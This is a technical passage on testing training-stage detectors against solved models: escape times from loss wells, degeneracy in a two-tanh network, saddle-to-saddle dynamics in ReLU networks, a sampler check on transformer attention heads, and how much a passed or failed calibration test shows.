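T is the temperature, which sets the noise strength, h is the barrier height, and d is the number of weights. The learning coefficient λ and multiplicity θ describe the starting well. The constant C depends on the well's volume and the curvature at the saddle on top of the barrier. The classical formula covers an isolated minimum with curvature in every direction, where λ = d/2 and the power of T disappears.

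A lower λ means a longer stay, because a more degenerate well has more volume at low loss. At T = 0.01, lowering λ by 1/2 makes the mean time ten times as long, if C and the barrier stay the same. Barrier height usually matters more. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 at the same temperature multiplies the time by about 150. The exponent depends on this height, not on the free-energy difference between stages that Lakkapragada used in the Arrhenius test.

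The proof needs several conditions:

- The loss is analytic and the weights are periodic, like angles, so that a run cannot drift off to infinity.
- The zero-loss weights form exactly two separate connected sets.
- All the lowest routes between them pass through one saddle, which has a single downhill direction and no flat ones.
- The noise has the same strength in every direction and everywhere in weight space.
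- The temperature is low, since the formula is exact only in the limit T → 0.

Wang and Zhu do not extend the result to stochastic gradient descent, whose noise depends on the weights. In a linear network without label noise, batch noise vanishes at zero loss, so a run that has reached a minimum stays there. The toy model of superposition does not meet the result's conditions either, because its loss is not analytic everywhere and its polygons have different, nonzero losses.

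The two-weight network with loss (ab − s)²/2 nearly has the right geometry. Its zero-loss weights form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and the saddle at the origin lies between them. But the curves extend to infinity, which violates the first condition. Crossing from one curve to the other would also reverse both signs and leave the network's function unchanged. Wang and Zhu likewise warn that separate wells may represent the same model. A detector that uses only the network's outputs should not mark such a crossing as a new stage.

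Even where the formula applies, it predicts only the mean escape time across runs. For ordinary wells at low temperature, escape times are close to exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation is about as large as their mean. If singular wells behave similarly, a tester needs about 100 runs to measure the mean to within 10%. The tester still has to score the detector against the observed crossing in each run.

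### Symptoms and remedies

| Assumption | Symptom when it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned start | Mode strengths start with mixed signs, and singular vectors turn while the loss is flat | Integrate from the actual weights, or start with W₂ = 0 and orthonormal columns in W₁ |
| Small, balanced start | The loss falls from the first step, and boundaries bunch together | Measure g and integrate with it, or shrink the weights |
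| Whitened inputs | Several mode strengths move in one jump | Whiten the actual sample and recalculate Σyx |
| Distinct targets | Network directions mix two target patterns | Spread the targets, or count the pair as one boundary |
| Small steps | Boundaries come late, or the loss oscillates and g changes | Halve the step size until the times stop moving |
| Exact arithmetic | The escape time changes with the number format | Start at a known distance from the saddle |
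| No batch noise | Boundaries scatter between batch orders | Average several runs and compare with full-batch training |
| Downhill transitions | The run leaves a minimum at random times | Repeat the run many times, and use the mean escape time only if its conditions hold |

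## What a passed test says about nonlinear networks

If a detector finds every boundary in a deep linear network, on time and without false alarms, we still need three assumptions to trust the boundaries it finds in a large language model. Changes in the language model must show up at least as clearly as those in the linear network. If the detector uses λ̂, the sampler must work as well on the language model's loss landscape as it did on the linear network's. And the language model must change in distinct steps, because otherwise there are no boundaries to find.

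### Transitions that the loss already shows

Furman and Lau acknowledge that when the modes of a linear network are well separated, the loss and the nuclear norm already show each transition. A detector could therefore pass the test by tracking the loss indirectly, so passing does not show that it would find a change that does not appear in the loss.

Furman and Lau add that in more general settings λ̂ detects changes that other measures miss, citing work by Chen and colleagues and by Hoogland and colleagues. The toy model of superposition studied by Chen and colleagues supports this claim only weakly, because each transition they observed in training led to a plateau with a visibly lower loss. The language model of Hoogland and colleagues is a better candidate, but it has no exact stage boundaries to check λ̂ against.

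Gradient flow limits how much the loss can hide, even in a nonlinear network. The weights move at speed ‖∇L‖, and the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖². If the weights travel a distance D in a time T, the loss must therefore fall by at least D²/T. A large, fast change always shows in the total loss of such a run. A change can go unnoticed only if it is small, slow, or simultaneous with others. (The bound does not hold for training with batch noise or adaptive step sizes.)

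Solved models can reproduce some of these hidden changes. In the two-matrix five-mode example, the slope of the loss has only two peaks. The slope of the nuclear norm also has only two, near t = 0.9 and t = 3.4. A detector that marks all five half-rises in this run therefore does more than find peaks in these two slopes.

Silent alignment, the phase in which the network's singular vectors rotate while the loss is still flat, is another useful test case. A detector of hidden changes should respond to it, but λ̂ probably would not, because the mode strengths are then too small for the sampler to detect.

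### Degeneracy that linear networks lack

In a deep linear network, λ always equals its upper bound, which is half the local codimension. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore warn in *From Global to Local* that linear networks do not show the full extent of degeneracy, and that anyone extrapolating from them must take this into account.

They also list several sources of degeneracy in nonlinear networks. For example, if two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, which leaves a free direction. By itself, a free direction lowers λ only by lowering the codimension, as in a linear network. Sampling is harder where the loss rises in every direction away from the optimal set, but rises so slowly in some directions that λ falls below the bound.

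Two tanh units are enough to produce such a case. Let the network's output be a₁tanh(b₁x) + a₂tanh(b₂x), let the target be zero, and start from a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and b₁ = b₂ = 0. Near this point the output is zero only if both b₁ and b₂ are zero, so the codimension is 2 and the bound on λ is 1. With a₁ and a₂ at their starting values, the output for small b₁ and b₂ is approximately

(b₁ + 2b₂)x − (b₁³ + 2b₂³)x³/3.

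Along the line b₁ = −2b₂, the linear terms cancel and leave 2b₂³x³, so the squared error grows only as the sixth power of b₂. Across the line, the error grows as the square of the distance from it. The width of the low-loss region therefore shrinks as ε^(1/2) across the line and its length as ε^(1/6) along it, and λ is the sum of these exponents, 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

This network is worth adding to an estimator test because different mistakes give different estimates of λ. A chain that has not yet explored the flat direction returns about 0.5, and a method that treats both directions as ordinary curvature returns 1. If tanh is replaced with the identity, the network is linear and λ is exactly 0.5, half the codimension, so the unfinished chain would pass.

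Furman and Lau mention exact values or bounds for several other nonlinear models, namely networks with one hidden layer, Boltzmann machines, Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models. Aoyagi's values for one layer of ReLU units are sums of coefficients of small linear networks, so they also equal the bound. For deep nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau think the accuracy of λ̂ can't be determined until mathematicians derive further exact values.

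### Many small changes at once

A large network's overall behaviour can change abruptly while each of its parts changes gradually. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many of them slowly developed induction-like behaviour, meaning that they continued patterns from earlier in the text. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and the sharp transition came from their combined effect.

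A made-up example shows one way this can happen. Suppose 20 heads each contribute an amount to the correct answer's score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, and the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(10−z)), where z is the sum of the contributions. Each head takes 80% of training to go from 10% to 90% of its final contribution, but the probability goes from 10% to 90% in 22% of training. The overall transition is real, but no head has a boundary at that time.

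This complicates the scoring of a detector that tracks individual components. Barez and colleagues point out that such a method may correctly find only gradual change. Scoring it against the sharp transition in overall performance would count a correct result as a miss. In a linear network with separated modes, by contrast, each drop in the loss belongs to a particular mode, so passing that test does not show that a detector can handle gradual component changes alongside a sharp overall transition.

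In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) discuss where the saddle-to-saddle picture stops applying. They contrast two ways structure can emerge. In the first, which includes saddle-to-saddle dynamics, individual neurons or directions grow out of a symmetric starting state and become parts of a precise mechanism. In the second, order appears across many interacting parts, as in a phase transition in physics. The saddle-to-saddle picture applies most directly early in training, in simple or low-dimensional tasks, and when the starting weights are so small that the run begins close to the saddle at the origin, a condition they call the ultra-rich regime.

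Their best example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. In one study they review, training started from very small weights, and individual neurons jumped one after another from near zero to become parts of the known algorithm. In another study, which started outside the ultra-rich regime, a phase transition involving many dimensions replaced these jumps. A detector tested only on the jumps might therefore fail on the phase transition, even though the task is the same.

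A training run that starts in the ultra-rich regime can leave it. Greenspan and colleagues mention a study in which the target changed during training and the network's forgetting did not decrease steadily. A detector's success at the first few boundaries is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform later in training.

They still value the saddle picture because it is fully tractable yet describes complex learning behaviour. They think its lessons probably extend to late training and larger starting weights, especially if researchers study the network at a suitable level of detail. This expectation is reasonable, but they do not test it on a detector.

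A large linear network whose task has a continuous range of singular values can at least serve as a control in which change is gradual. A detector that reports stages when this network is trained may also divide a language model's smooth progress into stages.

### Saddles in ReLU networks

Some evidence suggests that nonlinear networks follow similar dynamics. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how a deep ReLU network without biases leaves the saddle at the origin. Earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks mostly covered networks that behave like linear ones near the origin. A ReLU network does not, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

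Their analysis relies on the fact that, near the origin, multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network by α multiplies the change in the loss by about α^L. Gradient flow from the rescaled weights then follows the same path, scaled by α, but takes α^(−(L−2)) times as long. Deep linear networks have the same exponent. Halving the starting weights should therefore make the first plateau about twice as long with three layers and 16 times as long with six.

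This gives us a timing test for a nonlinear network even though the escape time itself is unknown. A tester can train a three-layer ReLU network twice, first from small random weights and then from the same weights halved, and check that the detector's first boundary comes about twice as late in the second run. Predicting the time itself would require knowing the escape speed, the rate at which the weights grow along the direction they take out of the saddle. Bantzis and colleagues note that finding the fastest escape direction is NP-hard even in shallow networks, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

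In a linear network, every weight matrix has rank 1 as the run leaves the origin. The main theorem of Bantzis and colleagues shows that in a deep ReLU network, the weight matrices of later layers are approximately rank 1 along the fastest escape direction. In layer ℓ, the first singular value is larger than the second by a factor of at least a constant times ℓ^(1/4). ReLU also has less effect in later layers, so they behave increasingly like linear layers.

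The theorem's constants are too large to guarantee much at ordinary depths. The theorem bounds the share of the sum of a layer's squared singular values that comes from all but the largest. This bound depends on the escape speed s and on the product of two norms, those of the data matrix and of the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs at the origin. If that product is 2s, the bound drops below 100% only after about layer 449. The theorem therefore explains a tendency but does not predict what a detector should find in a six-layer network.

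The early layers of a nonlinear network can behave differently from those of a linear one. Bantzis and colleagues place eight points evenly around a circle and give them alternating labels of +1 and −1. For a three-layer ReLU network, the fastest escape direction with only rank-1 matrices has a speed of √2 − 1, or about 0.414. A direction whose first matrix has rank 2 has a speed of 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to escape along the faster direction. A rank-counting detector that assumes each transition adds one to the rank of every layer would misread this escape.

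They also trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST from small weights and found two distinct saddles. After the network escaped the first saddle, each layer had a single dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. We would expect this pattern from a linear network that learns one mode and then another.

The MNIST run is encouraging but limited as a calibration result, because the theory covers only the first escape and Bantzis and colleagues do not compare the plateaus with predicted times. They also saw more distinct plateaus with six layers than with four, and suggest that ReLU networks may need both small starting weights and large depth to show clear stages. In a linear network, smaller starting weights are enough. A shallow ReLU network could therefore lack clear stages even when a linear network with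 the same small starting weights has them.

For later saddles, they conjecture that the quantity that increases is the bottleneck rank, the smallest intermediate dimension possible when a function is written as one function followed by another. If the conjecture is right, a rank-based detector should measure the middle layers of a ReLU network, since layers near the input and output can have a higher rank.

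The evidence for transformers, the architecture of most language models, is less direct. Greenspan and colleagues interpret Hoogland and colleagues' results as evidence of approximate saddle-to-saddle structure early in training. But Hoogland and colleagues found their stage boundaries with λ̂, so using those boundaries to justify trust in λ̂ would be partly circular. Barez and colleagues also consider the link between saddles and attention-head specialization not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

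### The attention-head test

Hitchcock and Hoogland's *From Global to Local* appears to be the only direct attempt to carry a calibration result over to a language model. They compare plain SGLD with RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, their preferred sampler for large linear networks, on individual attention heads of a small transformer.

The transformer had four layers of eight heads each and no other processing layers. It represented each token with 256 numbers, and each head worked with 32. Hitchcock and Hoogland trained it for 75,000 steps on the Pile, a large collection of text. At various checkpoints they estimated λ for one head at a time, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003.

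Since nobody knows the true λ of an attention head, Hitchcock and Hoogland judged the samplers by their stability. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gave more consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, it returned numerical errors, whereas plain SGLD could produce plausible values with no obvious warning.

The plots cover only the second head in the third layer. The reported computing time of two hours also matches a single head, since two samplers at four step sizes make eight curves, at 15 minutes each. One head is not enough to show that the result holds for the other 31.

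Stability is also a poor measure of accuracy. Judged on stability alone, the preconditioned sampler would have ranked above plain SGLD at generic points in small linear networks, where plain SGLD was more accurate. The attention-head result supports the practical advice about step sizes and visible failures, but not the claim that the curve follows λ.

We can make this test stricter without knowing λ. An attention head contains two matrix products like those in a linear network, query times key and value times output. Without biases, the four matrices have 32,768 weights. If they have full rank, changes of basis inside the two products give 2 × 32² = 2,048 directions in which the weights can move without changing either product. At a minimum of the loss, λ for the head is therefore at most (32,768 − 2,048)/2 = 15,360, and an estimate well above this is wrong.

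The same symmetry provides a check below that limit. Rotating the 32 internal dimensions of the query and key matrices together leaves the head's function and its λ unchanged. Plain SGLD should give the same distribution of estimates after the rotation, because its noise is equally strong in all directions. RMSProp scales each weight separately, so its estimates could change. A change would reveal a sampler error that we might miss by only checking consistency across step sizes.

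### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A failure on a solved model is strong evidence against a detector if the run followed the exact solution and contained a signal the detector could find. A λ-based detector that reports no transition in a wide linear network, where λ never changes, has not failed. The test does not apply to a detector that measures attention patterns, because a linear network has none. But if a general-purpose detector misses well-separated transitions in a small network with little noise, we have no good reason to expect it to do better in a language model, where the changes may overlap and the true boundaries are unknown.

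A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because many detectors that would fail on a language model can pass an easy test. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the detectors that work on language models would pass on a linear network, and so would 60% of those that do not. If we start with a 50% chance that a detector works, a pass raises it to 60% and a failure lowers it to 20%.

Harder tests make a pass more informative. If tests with overlapping modes, silent alignment and the two-tanh network reduced the pass rates to 80% for detectors that work and 20% for those that don't, a pass would raise the chance that a detector works from 50% to 80%, and a failure would still lower it to 20%.
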